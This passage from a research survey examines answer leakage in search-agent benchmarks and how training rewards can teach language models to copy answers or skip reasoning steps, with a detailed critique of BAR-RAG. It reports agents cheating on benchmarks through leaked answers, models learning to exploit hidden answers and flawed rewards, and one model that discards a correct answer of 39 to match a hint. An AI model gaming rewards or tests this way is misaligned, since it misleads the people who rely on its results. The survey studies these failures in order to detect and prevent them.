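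A blocklist therefore needs a second check. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and people then checked the cases it flagged. The company later found three more cases of cheating that this process had missed, and correcting for them lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This stricter filter may have removed copies of the questions, but it also removed newer pages with legitimate evidence. It could also miss pages without a recorded date.

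### Fixed collections

A fixed collection, such as the roughly 100,000 documents in BrowseComp-Plus, keeps out new copies of the questions and lets other researchers repeat a test exactly, but it takes a lot of work to build. Chen and colleagues first had OpenAI's o3 model search for evidence for each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking and completing that evidence.

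About a third of the original questions were excluded, many because o3 gave no usable evidence, a web page was inaccessible, or the annotators could not complete the evidence in a reasonable time. The remaining questions may therefore be easier than the original set. Scores also depend on the retriever. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with a dense retriever.

Chen and colleagues gathered the documents specifically for these questions, so the search is narrower than on the web. *CORE* (2026) uses a later variant that replaces them with 553 million web documents from a collection built for other purposes. This variant drops further questions because it keeps only those for which the collection supports every hop.

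A fixed collection can also contain leaked answers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that in closed settings the risk shifts to answers in the search index. Wang and colleagues found something similar with Valyu, an agent that appears to search selected sources instead of the whole web. They detected no leakage on 100 MedQA questions, but on PubMedQA they reported leakage on 65 of 100 questions in one part of the paper and 78% in another. The PubMedQA questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database that Valyu searches.

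### Private questions and recent events

Wang and colleagues also recommend private test sets. Keeping the questions unpublished prevents an agent from finding their answers in a copy of the benchmark, but outsiders then can't check the questions for errors or repeat the test. The questions are also hard to keep private because, as Han and colleagues point out, published search logs can spread them. Neither group measured how well private questions work.

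An agent can still answer from memory when leaked copies of the benchmark are blocked. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp without any tools, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. An agent that already suspects the answer can search only to confirm it and skip much of the search that the benchmark was meant to test.

*LiveBrowseComp* also offers a remedy, a set of 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the set was built. The facts come from six regularly updated databases on subjects such as films, sports matches and earthquakes, and exclude widely reported events. Every model tested answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly without search.

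With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores (the abstract gives 25 to 40). The creators attribute the drop to models being less able to rely on stored knowledge, because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. This is reasonable evidence, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. The lower scores might also partly reflect the absence of leaked answers, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of memory.

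The main drawback of such questions is the human work they require. Three people tried to solve each one, and the creators discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Other checkers looked for older pages that would make the recent fact unnecessary. The work also has to be repeated, because later models may learn the facts in training. The creators have posted the dataset on Hugging Face, so search agents may eventually find its answers there too.

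## Does training on easy evidence teach a model to skip steps?

Passages that reveal the answer distort test scores, and during training they could also teach a model to copy more, because copying earns rewards. Sun and colleagues make this argument and propose training on harder evidence. Whether the argument holds depends on how often copying succeeds compared with working through the steps.

### When a reward for correct answers favours copying

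Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the lighthouse question. In four it copies a likely town from a single passage, and in the other four it identifies the architect first. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The table applies the GRPO formula to three invented outcomes and adds up the advantages for each method.

| Evidence | Copying: correct attempts | Both hops: correct attempts | Advantage if correct / if wrong | Total for copying | Total for both hops |
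|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage reveals the answer | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| A distractor often defeats copying | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +1 / −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Both routes always work | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals indicate only the direction of the update, but they show that training can strengthen copying while weakening the two-hop route. In the first row, training weakens the two-hop route because that route fails more often than copying.

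In the last row, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training does not favor copying. The risk is greatest when copying works reliably but working through every step sometimes fails.

GRPO cannot separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt because it gives every token in the attempt the same advantage (*SearchEyes*, 2026). Search-R1 leaves the retrieved text out of the update (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026), but this doesn't prevent copying, since the model writes the copied answer itself.

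Training sets contain questions labeled as multi-hop even though the starting passage states the answer. *Dr. Free* (2026) shows examples, labeled as two to four hops, from an automatic question generator called Dr. Zero.

### Raising the share of shortcut questions

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of easy training questions in supervised learning, where a model learns from correct answers rather than rewards. They built two datasets from SQuAD in which every item has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

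One dataset, with 6,306 training items, allows a shortcut based on the type of answer. In one example, the question is when Luther graduated. In the full passage, he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version omits the sentence with the 1501 date, so a model can answer by picking the only year.

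The other dataset, with 7,562 training items, allows word matching. Its challenging version contains only a paraphrase of the sentence that gives the answer. The shortcut version also contains the original sentence, which shares most of its words with the question.

Lai and colleagues trained two readers, BiDAF and BERT, on mixtures containing 0% to 90% shortcut versions, and repeated each run five times. As the share of shortcut versions rose, both readers did worse on challenging questions in both datasets. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions fell from 69% with no shortcut versions to 55% with 90%, while its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady.

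To find out why, they measured how hard each kind of question was to learn. They trained BERT on 1,000 questions of only one kind and counted the training steps it needed. They also hid part of BERT's last layer to see how many of that layer's units the model needed.

| Answer-type dataset | Shortcut questions | Challenging questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach 90% F1 | 250 | 350 |
| Units in the last layer to reach 91% F1 | 96 | 384 |

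The shortcut was easier to learn, and models trained on a mix of questions learned it first. BiDAF's score on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut versions, its score on challenging questions changed little over the next 800 steps. When 10% were, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and narrowed to 24. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut solves most of the training questions, the few that remain do little to make the model learn anything harder.

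Both readers did much better on shortcut questions even after training on challenging questions alone, so part of the gap had another cause, probably guessing among entities of the right type. Lai and colleagues therefore made a variant that replaces names, dates and places at random, so that the question word no longer indicates the answer. With this variant, the gap almost disappeared after training on challenging questions alone, but it still grew as the share of shortcut versions in the training data rose.

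This is good evidence that the mixture of training questions affects what a reader learns, but it is less clear that the shortcut questions did harm. The training set stayed the same size, so when 90% of the questions had shortcuts, only about 630 of the 6,306 required recognising a paraphrase. A reader trained on those 630 alone might have done just as badly, in which case the shortcut questions only failed to teach the skill. The questions also need only one passage, so the skipped step is recognising a paraphrase rather than connecting information across passages.

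### Training with the answer in the prompt

For reinforcement learning, the cleanest comparison comes from mathematics and code. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small language models, some on ordinary problems and others on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. In mathematics, the question number was the answer. The original model did not use this pattern, but it learned to during training and earned more reward than the model trained on ordinary problems. It did badly when the hidden answer was removed or made misleading.

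In one problem, 93 students take mathematics, a foreign language or both, and the task is to find how many take only mathematics. With no answer in the prompt, a model trained on hidden answers correctly worked out 39. It then wrote that 28 better fit "typical problem constraints" and answered 28.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of such copying in the model's confidence. They stopped the reasoning after each step, made the model begin its answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities for the next token were:

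confidence = Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over all possible next tokens i

Confidence is 0 when the model is certain and negative otherwise. If the model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%, confidence is about −0.20. With four equally likely tokens, it is −1.39. The detector takes the area under the confidence curve over the whole reasoning, so a model that settles on an answer early gets a high score.

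An answer counted as a shortcut if it was correct with the hint but wrong without it. The same detector was also applied to models trained with a flawed reward, such as one that accepted any number divisible by 5. For those models, an answer counted as a shortcut if only the flawed rule accepted it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance.

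| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that a Stanford professor gave the answer | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| Training with the answer hidden in the prompt | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Training with a flawed reward | 0.928 | 0.773 |

When GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for signs of a shortcut in the hidden-answer mathematics problems, it achieved a detection F1 of 0.62, lower than the confidence method's 0.90. This supports the earlier doubt about counting the steps a model writes down.

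The training result probably applies to retrieval in one respect, because a model can learn to rely on an answer in its input if that answer reliably earns a reward. But unlike a question number, which is not evidence for anything, a passage may fully justify its answer. A retrieval model's training may also include misleading passages, which would reduce the reward for copying indiscriminately.

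The detection method would need more changes, because a model can solve a mathematics problem without the hint but usually can't answer a question about an obscure lighthouse without the passage that names the town. Removing that passage would show that the model depends on the answer in it, not that the model skipped a step. Early confidence is also reasonable if the model has just received a sentence that answers the question. A more useful sign would be high confidence in "Eskerby" before the model has any evidence of who designed the lighthouse.

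### Answer-only rewards and search agents

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that search agents check less after such training. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate successful searches, then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. To measure how thoroughly the model worked, they split each question into factual statements. For the lighthouse question, these would be that a certain person designed the lighthouse and that this person was born in a certain town.

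A second version of the agent also earned a reward for establishing these statements. A statement counted only if the agent named the people or things involved, cited pages that supported it, and could link it to the final answer through other supported statements. The first three rows of the table are averages on a subset of BrowseComp, where each question had about ten statements.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for answers only | Reward for answers and evidence |
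|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements supported by the cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported statements linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| BrowseComp accuracy, 64,000-token limit | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| BrowseComp accuracy, 128,000-token limit | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

When rewarded only for its answers, the agent became more accurate under the shorter limit used in training but supported fewer statements. It also lost accuracy when it was allowed to search more. In Zhang and colleagues' case studies, it settled on an answer from the last few hops and left other conditions unchecked.

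The length limit may explain part of this. An attempt that exceeded it received no reward, so the agent had a reason to search less even if it never copied an answer. Both versions searched less early in training, but the version with the evidence reward later began to search more, so the limit did not force the agent to keep cutting back. However, the differences in the number of statements are fairly small, and they depend on what the agent wrote in its final response, which might leave out facts it had checked.

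The evidence reward also gives the model something to learn from when every answer is correct. The combined reward is

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of statements established / highest share in the group)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose all eight attempts at the lighthouse question are correct, but four establish both statements and four only one. The rewards are then 1 and 0.85, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With answers as the only reward, all eight advantages would have been zero.

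Both versions trained on the same questions, so this experiment shows that the choice of reward matters but not what effect easier evidence has.

### Agents that paste the whole question

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam et al., 2026) kept the reward the same and changed the questions. A program generated a fictional world of 1,000 people, an article about each one, and questions about their friends and relatives. Because the world was invented, agents could not rely on stored knowledge and had to search the articles for answers.

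In one version, the questions were chains of up to seven hops, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" Another version added up to three conditions, such as a hobby, an occupation or a date of birth. These conditions make the questions easier to search, even though they also seem to make them more demanding. If only one person in the collection has a certain date of birth, a query containing the whole question can bring up that person's article, so the agent doesn't need to find the other people in the chain.

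Agents trained with these conditions learned to do that. They kept the habit on real questions, using the full question as their first query in an "overwhelming majority" of attempts, according to Kabra and colleagues. If the search failed, they almost always rephrased the same query. Real questions seldom include such distinctive details, and these agents did worse on real questions than agents trained on hops alone.

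Kabra and colleagues compare two agents, both based on Qwen2.5-3B, on a MuSiQue question that asks what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of *Valotte*. The agent trained with conditions searched for the whole question, then ran five nearly identical searches and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", which is by the performer himself. The agent trained on hops alone searched for who performed *Valotte*, found Julian Lennon, then searched for what McCartney wrote for him and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

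Training on hops alone also considerably raised scores on real benchmarks, although the training data covered only invented people. The table shows F1 before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 30.3 → 56.4 | 21.9 → 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 11.5 → 37.5 | 9.4 → 35.9 |

This is the best evidence that a search agent can learn a shortcut from its training questions and apply it to questions where it fails. The agents started from the same models, used the same articles and had the same kind of reward, and the missing step is directly visible in their queries. However, the conditions changed the wording of the questions as well as how easy they were to search. One of the two Llama runs with conditions also became unstable, and Kabra and colleagues used an earlier saved version of that model.

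The shortcut here is also in the search. The conditions help the retriever find the right article, but they do not put the answer to a multi-hop question into one sentence. An agent trained on passages that reveal the answer might learn a different habit.

### Learning to answer from memory

Kabra and colleagues also compared training on their fictional world with training on real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested the agents on two versions of the SynthWorlds benchmark that share the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names. A model can draw on stored knowledge only in the version with real names. The table gives F1 scores for one training run of each kind.

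| Model and training | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Trained on real questions | 37.6 | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained in the fictional world | 35.9 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| Trained on real questions | 43.2 | 33.8 | 9.4 |
| Trained in the fictional world | 40.3 | 41.8 | −1.5 |

They conclude that real questions let an agent use memorised facts as a shortcut, while the fictional world forces it to search. The fictional world seems to reduce the advantage of familiar names, but training on real questions probably did not make the models rely more on memory. The gap between scores with real and invented names grew in points, but both scores rose, and the score with invented names rose proportionally more. It went from 56% to 67% of the score with real names for the smaller model, and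 from 66% to 78% for the larger one.

### Easier contexts that helped

Some easy training material improves results. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, trained a reader called RAG-RL, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and cite the supporting passages. They used GRPO and varied only the number of distractors in the training contexts:

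- **Max:** every question comes with all its distractors, as in the test.
- **Linear:** the number of distractors rises steadily during training.
- **Min-max:** the first half of the questions have at most one distractor each, and the second half have all of them.

Each version trained on about 5,000 questions. The table gives F1 scores on MuSiQue.

| Training | Answers, with distractors | Citations, with distractors | Answers, supporting passages only |
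|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 25.4 | 41.2 |
| Max | 40.9 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| Linear | 44.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 |
| Min-max | 47.2 | 64.5 | 65.1 |

The reader learned more from a mixture of easy and hard contexts than from hard ones alone, even when the test was hard. Answer scores also improved on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, by about 3 points with min-max. The order mattered little. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the linear version, its answer score on MuSiQue fell only from 44.7 to 44.3.

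This is a real problem for the idea that easy evidence is always harmful. Removing distractors should make it easier to guess an answer by its type, as it does in the lighthouse example. But the easy contexts still contained all the supporting passages, and a guess did not earn the full reward. A correct answer was worth 5 points. Citations were worth 5 times the share of supporting passages cited, minus 2 for each wrong one. For a two-hop question with one distractor, the possible rewards for a correct answer, leaving out a separate reward for formatting, were:

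| Passages cited | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both supporting passages | 10 |
| Both supporting passages and the distractor | 8 |
| The last-hop passage alone | 7.5 |

The citation reward may therefore have kept the reader from learning to skip steps, a habit that an answer-only reward would encourage. It protected less against this on three- and four-hop questions, because the easiest contexts had no distractors and the reader could earn the full citation reward by citing every passage.

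Better answers do not prove better reasoning. Training with min-max and a reward for formatting alone still raised the answer score to 41.3, which is 15 of the 21 points gained over the untrained model. The citation score depended much more on the other rewards, rising from 42.2 with the formatting reward alone to 64.5 with all the rewards.

The results by number of hops are also mixed. In a larger run with 19,900 training questions, switching from max to min-max raised the answer score on four-hop questions from 39.2 to 51.2, but raised the citation score only from 48.2 to 50.9. The model may therefore have reached some of the additional correct answers without using all the supporting passages, though citation scores can miss evidence that a model used but did not cite.

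The benefit also does not extend to every training method. When Huang and colleagues had the model imitate its own correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning, min-max scored 26.4 on MuSiQue answers, compared with 42.8 for max. They attribute this to a shortage of good training examples that include all the distractors.

Huang and colleagues found that the reader learned less from questions the original model had failed in all eight attempts than from questions it could sometimes answer. They suggest the reason is that the failed questions more often produced groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. Making all the training evidence as hard as possible could therefore waste as much training as making it trivial.

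### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares two copies of a model trained on the same questions, one with passages that reveal the answer and the other with evidence spread across several passages, with everything else equal. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *FORT-Searcher*. They trained the same model on four sets of 3,000 recorded searches, all carried out by the same larger model. Three sets used existing questions, and the fourth used new questions designed to resist shortcuts.

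| Training questions | Average retrieval calls | Round in which the answer first appears | BrowseComp accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7% |
| Existing | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7% |
| Existing | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7% |
| Shortcut-resistant | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9% |

The last two rows are matched on the amount of searching, so longer searches alone can't explain the 3.2-point gain. That gain is smaller than the 5 points gained by increasing calls from 30 to 100 with existing questions, although the answer also appeared later in those longer searches.

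Deng and colleagues then removed some of the protections against shortcuts from their questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 58.1%, and to 54.9% when they removed more. But the questions also needed far fewer searches without the protections, so this test doesn't show whether accuracy fell because of the shortcuts or because the model had less practice searching.

The matched comparison still uses different questions, which may vary in subject and quality as well as in how they expose the answer. The model also learned by imitating another model's searches, so the experiment can't show whether rewards strengthen copying. And BrowseComp accuracy measures how often the trained agent finds the answer, so an agent could score higher because it searches better in general, without skipping fewer steps.

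## Does choosing harder evidence in training make a model reason better?

If easy passages can teach a model to copy, an obvious remedy is to train it on harder ones. Sun and colleagues propose BAR-RAG, in which a second model chooses training passages for the reader, the model that answers the questions. It aims for sets of passages from which the reader answers correctly about half the time. In a lay summary, they write that the reader "learns to reason through difficult evidence". BAR-RAG raises scores, but much of the gain seems to come from training the reader with reinforcement learning rather than from the choice of passages. None of the experiments tests whether the reader skips fewer steps.

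### How BAR-RAG chooses passages

For each training question, a dense retriever fetches 25 passages from Wikipedia. A language model called the selector picks five of them, and the reader answers from those five. To train the selector, Sun and colleagues sample eight different sets of five passages and have the reader answer ten times from each set. If p is the share of correct answers and c is the target share, the set earns

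boundary reward = min( p/c, (1 − p)/(1 − c) )

Sun and colleagues set c to 0.5, which gives these values:

| Correct answers out of 10 | p/c | (1 − p)/(1 − c) | Boundary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A set from which the reader always succeeds therefore earns as little as one from which it always fails. Two smaller terms complete the reward:

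reward = boundary reward + 0.2 × relevance − count penalty

Relevance is the retriever's average score for the chosen passages, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The count penalty is 0.5 for each passage above or below five, up to 1. A badly formed choice, such as one that lists a passage twice, earns nothing.

For example, a set with a relevance of 0.6 that leads to five correct answers out of ten earns a reward of 1 + 0.12 = 1.12. A more relevant set, at 0.9, that leads to nine correct answers earns only 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38. Relevance can change the reward by at most 0.2, the same amount as one more or one fewer correct answer.

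The selector's prompt also includes an instruction to avoid sets in which one passage states the answer directly, unless the question would otherwise be unanswerable. But the reward does not measure whether the selector follows this instruction.

Sun and colleagues train the selector only on questions of medium difficulty. They keep a question if the reader's average success rate across the eight sets is between 25% and 85% and the variance of the eight rates is above 0.02. The second condition should favour questions for which the choice of passages matters. However, each rate is a noisy estimate based on ten answers. If the true success rate were 50% for all eight sets, chance alone would produce an average variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025. Many questions could therefore pass the test even if the choice of passages made no difference.

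In the second stage, Sun and colleagues freeze the selector and train the reader on the sets it chooses, using all the questions. Most of the reader's reward depends on its answer, and a fifth depends on its citations. The reader gets the full citation reward for citing exactly two passages, half for one or three, and none otherwise, regardless of which passages it cites. If it copied "Eskerby" from one passage and cited the sentence about the ferry as its second source, it would still get the full citation reward.

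The two stages alternate for three rounds. As the reader improves, sets it used to get right half the time become easy, so the selector has to find harder ones. After training, Sun and colleagues discard the selector and the reader works with the retriever's top five passages, so the method adds no computation when the system is in use.

### The Claudio López example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a question that asks for a retired Argentine forward who was one of Valencia CF's main players. The gold answer is Claudio Javier López. The selector includes the two key passages in every round, but it moves them down the list and places more misleading passages around them, such as a profile of Mario Kempes, another Argentine forward.

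| Round | 1st passage | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | Key | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Misleading |
| 2 | Key | Misleading | Key | Misleading | Irrelevant |
| 3 | Misleading | Misleading | Key | Misleading | Key |

The selected passages still contain the answer. In the first round, one key passage describes López as a retired Argentine forward and one of Valencia's main attacking players. This answers the whole question, so the reader does not need the other key passage. Moving such a passage from first to third place may make it harder to find, especially since models tend to overlook passages in the middle of a text, but it does not add a reasoning step.

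The example also seems to be more an illustration than a record of what the selector did. The selector can only choose from a fixed pool of passages, but the passages in the example change wording between rounds. The second key passage names López in the first round but later mentions only "a fast Argentine forward".

Kempes is arguably a correct answer too. One of the misleading passages describes him as a retired Argentine forward and one of Valencia's most iconic players. Sun and colleagues exclude him partly because he played in a different era, but the question does not mention an era. A reader that split its answers evenly between the two names would be marked right about half the time, and the selector would earn the highest boundary reward for choosing those passages.

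### How much scores improve

Sun and colleagues trained three models on 79,168 questions from Natural Questions and 8,757 from HotpotQA, then tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows average exact match as a percentage. Supervised fine-tuning means training the reader model to reproduce correct answers from the top five retrieved passages.

| Model | Plain retrieval | Retrieval with a reranker | Supervised fine-tuning | BAR-RAG |
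|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 31.0 | 34.5 | 40.7 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 10.3 points over plain retrieval. The average gain over supervised fine-tuning is 5.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions is 51.2% in the text but 46.9% in the results table and in the conference slides by Sun and colleagues. With the lower score, the gain over supervised fine-tuning on that benchmark is 4.2 points instead of 8.5.

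The gains are not clear evidence of better multi-step reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest gain over supervised fine-tuning was 14.6 points on PopQA, a set of single-hop questions. The next largest was 12.5 points on Bamboogle, a multi-hop benchmark with only 125 questions, so the gain was about 16 more correct answers. On MuSiQue, the score rose from 6.8% to 9.1%. Scores there may be low partly because a single search often fails to find every passage that a long chain of reasoning requires.

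Sun and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved passages from 1 to 30. Readers trained with BAR-RAG beat plain retrieval at every number, with the largest gains when there were few passages. Sun and colleagues present this as a sign of robust reasoning. But a reader with only one passage cannot connect it to another, so its gain must have some other cause, such as extracting answers more accurately.

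About 90% of the training questions come from Natural Questions, which is mainly single-hop. For most of them, harder evidence means the reader has to find one fact among more confusing distractors, which is a useful skill but a different one from connecting two facts.

### What the selector adds

To find out which parts of the method matter, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the results on three benchmarks. The table adds the scores of plain retrieval and supervised fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B, for comparison. (The slides label the test as Llama-3.1-8B, but the full system's scores match those of Qwen2.5-7B in the main results.)

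| Version | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| Full BAR-RAG | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| No trained selector | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| No training of the reader | 39.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| No boundary reward | 43.4 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 40.2 |
| No relevance reward | 46.1 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 43.5 |
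| No filtering of questions | 42.6 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| No citation reward | 45.3 | 44.8 | 37.9 | 42.7 |

Without the trained selector, BAR-RAG trains the reader with reinforcement learning on ordinary retrieved passages. This version still averages 42.2%, 2 points below the full system. It achieves 10.6 of the 12.6 points that the full system gains over plain retrieval, so most of the improvement does not require harder evidence.

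HotpotQA is the only multi-hop benchmark of the three, and the model scores higher on it without the selector (41.9%) than with it (38.8%). Sun and colleagues conclude from this test that ordinary retrieval is insufficient for robust multi-hop reasoning, but this result suggests the opposite. The difference is probably too large to be due to which questions were in the test, since HotpotQA has 7,405 of them, but it could still be due to chance differences between training runs. The selector raises scores on Natural Questions and PopQA by 4.8 and 4.4 points.

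Removing the boundary reward lowers the average by 4 points, to 2 points below the system with no trained selector. A selector trained without the reward seems to harm the reader, so part of the reward's 4-point benefit comes from preventing this harm. Without filtering, the average falls further, to about the level of supervised fine-tuning.

The score of the version without reader training is harder to explain. If Sun and colleagues discarded the selector before the test, as in the full method, this version would use the original reader and the original passages, so it should score the same as plain retrieval. But it averages about 5 points more. Perhaps they kept the selector for this test. Or the prompt, which asks for brief reasoning with citations, may raise scores by itself. In that case, some of BAR-RAG's gain over plain retrieval does not come from training.

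### Reasoning or noise?

A good argument for training on questions that a model gets right about half the time is that their rewards vary the most. When rewards are either 1 or 0, their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, as *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adds that a group with k correct attempts out of G contains k(G − k) pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. With ten attempts, there are 25 pairs if five are correct and 9 if nine are correct. The latter paper also cautions that neither argument is a proof, and relies on experiments instead.

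These arguments concern how much a model can learn from a question, not what it learns. Sun and colleagues go further and claim in their slides that evidence near the 50% mark is hard enough that the reader "must reason". The lighthouse question shows why this does not follow. All three of these invented sets would earn the full boundary reward:

| Passages about the lighthouse question | Why the reader is right half the time |
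|---|---|
| Both supporting passages, and Renn's birthplace | It connects the two facts in half of its attempts |
| Merrick's and Renn's birthplaces, but nothing on who designed the lighthouse | It guesses between two towns |
| The sentence about the architect, "a native of Eskerby" | It always finds the town but adds extra words to its answer half the time |

Only training on the first set rewards the reader model for connecting facts. Training on the second strengthens whichever guesses happened to be right, and training on the third teaches the model to write shorter answers.

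The third case is a real possibility because of how Sun and colleagues decide that an answer is correct. In selector training, an answer counts if its total reward is at least 0.8. Under their weights, only an exact match can reach this threshold. If a reader answered the football question with "Claudio López", as the passages call him, its F1 would be 0.8 because the gold answer includes "Javier". Even with full marks for citations, its reward would be

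0.8 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0) + 0.2 = 0.648

This answer counts as wrong unless the dataset also accepts the shorter name. A set can therefore seem harder than it is because of how the reader phrases a name.

The success rate is also only an estimate. With ten attempts and a true rate of 50%, its standard error is about 16 percentage points. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) similarly notes that a predicted success rate near 50% does not mean the question's true rate is near 50%.

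Sun and colleagues also treat occasional success as a sign that the passages contain enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by having a language model judge whether each question's passages were enough to answer it. When they were not, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to facts the models had learned in training. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time, so a set of passages with no useful evidence can earn the full boundary reward.

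A success rate near 50% could therefore come from reasoning, guessing, partial memory or inconsistent wording. *Dr. Free* argues more generally that difficulty alone does not show whether a question requires all of its evidence.

### The missing test for skipped steps

Sun and colleagues tested whether their trained Qwen2.5-7B reader uses its evidence. They noted which passages it cited, then ran it again either without those passages or with only those passages. The table gives exact-match scores as percentages.

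| Benchmark | All passages | Cited passages removed | Cited passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.9 | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| HotpotQA | 38.8 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Bamboogle | 39.6 | 15.3 | 40.1 |

The large drops are good evidence that the reader depends on the passages it cites. But like other tests that remove the answer, this one does not show whether the reader skipped a reasoning step. Sun and colleagues also did not run the test on a reader trained without the selector, so the result can't show that training on harder evidence changed anything.

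The drop on HotpotQA may also slightly overstate how much the reader depends on its cited passages. Without them, the reader scored 12.2%, but the original model scored 18.3% with no passages at all. The remaining passages may have misled the reader, or it may have followed the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages.

A more direct test would remove only the first-hop passage, as in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, and compare the BAR-RAG reader with one trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary passages. If BAR-RAG had taught its reader to complete the first hop, the BAR-RAG reader should lose more of its correct answers than the other reader. A second test would use near-identical false documents, like those of Jiang and Bansal.

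Researchers could also check the evidence before training by giving the reader each chosen passage alone and counting how often one is enough to answer the question. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) filters out questions that a single piece of evidence can answer, along with those a model always or never answers correctly. It then adds distractors that share people, relations or answer types with the real evidence chain, and discards any that contain the gold answer or make the question ambiguous. This last rule might have excluded the passage about Kempes.

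### Making search results worse over time

A year before BAR-RAG, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) made evidence harder in a different way in *ZeroSearch*. They trained search agents without a real search engine. Whenever an agent issues a query, a second language model is prompted to write five short documents, either a "useful" set or a "noisy" one. In the published examples, only the useful sets contain the correct answer.

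The share of noisy responses rises as training proceeds. At step i of m, the probability of a noisy response is

start + (end − start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75 over training. It is 0.25 halfway through and about 0.46 three-quarters of the way through, so most of the increase comes late. The agent is meant to learn how to search and format an answer first, and then how to cope with poor results.

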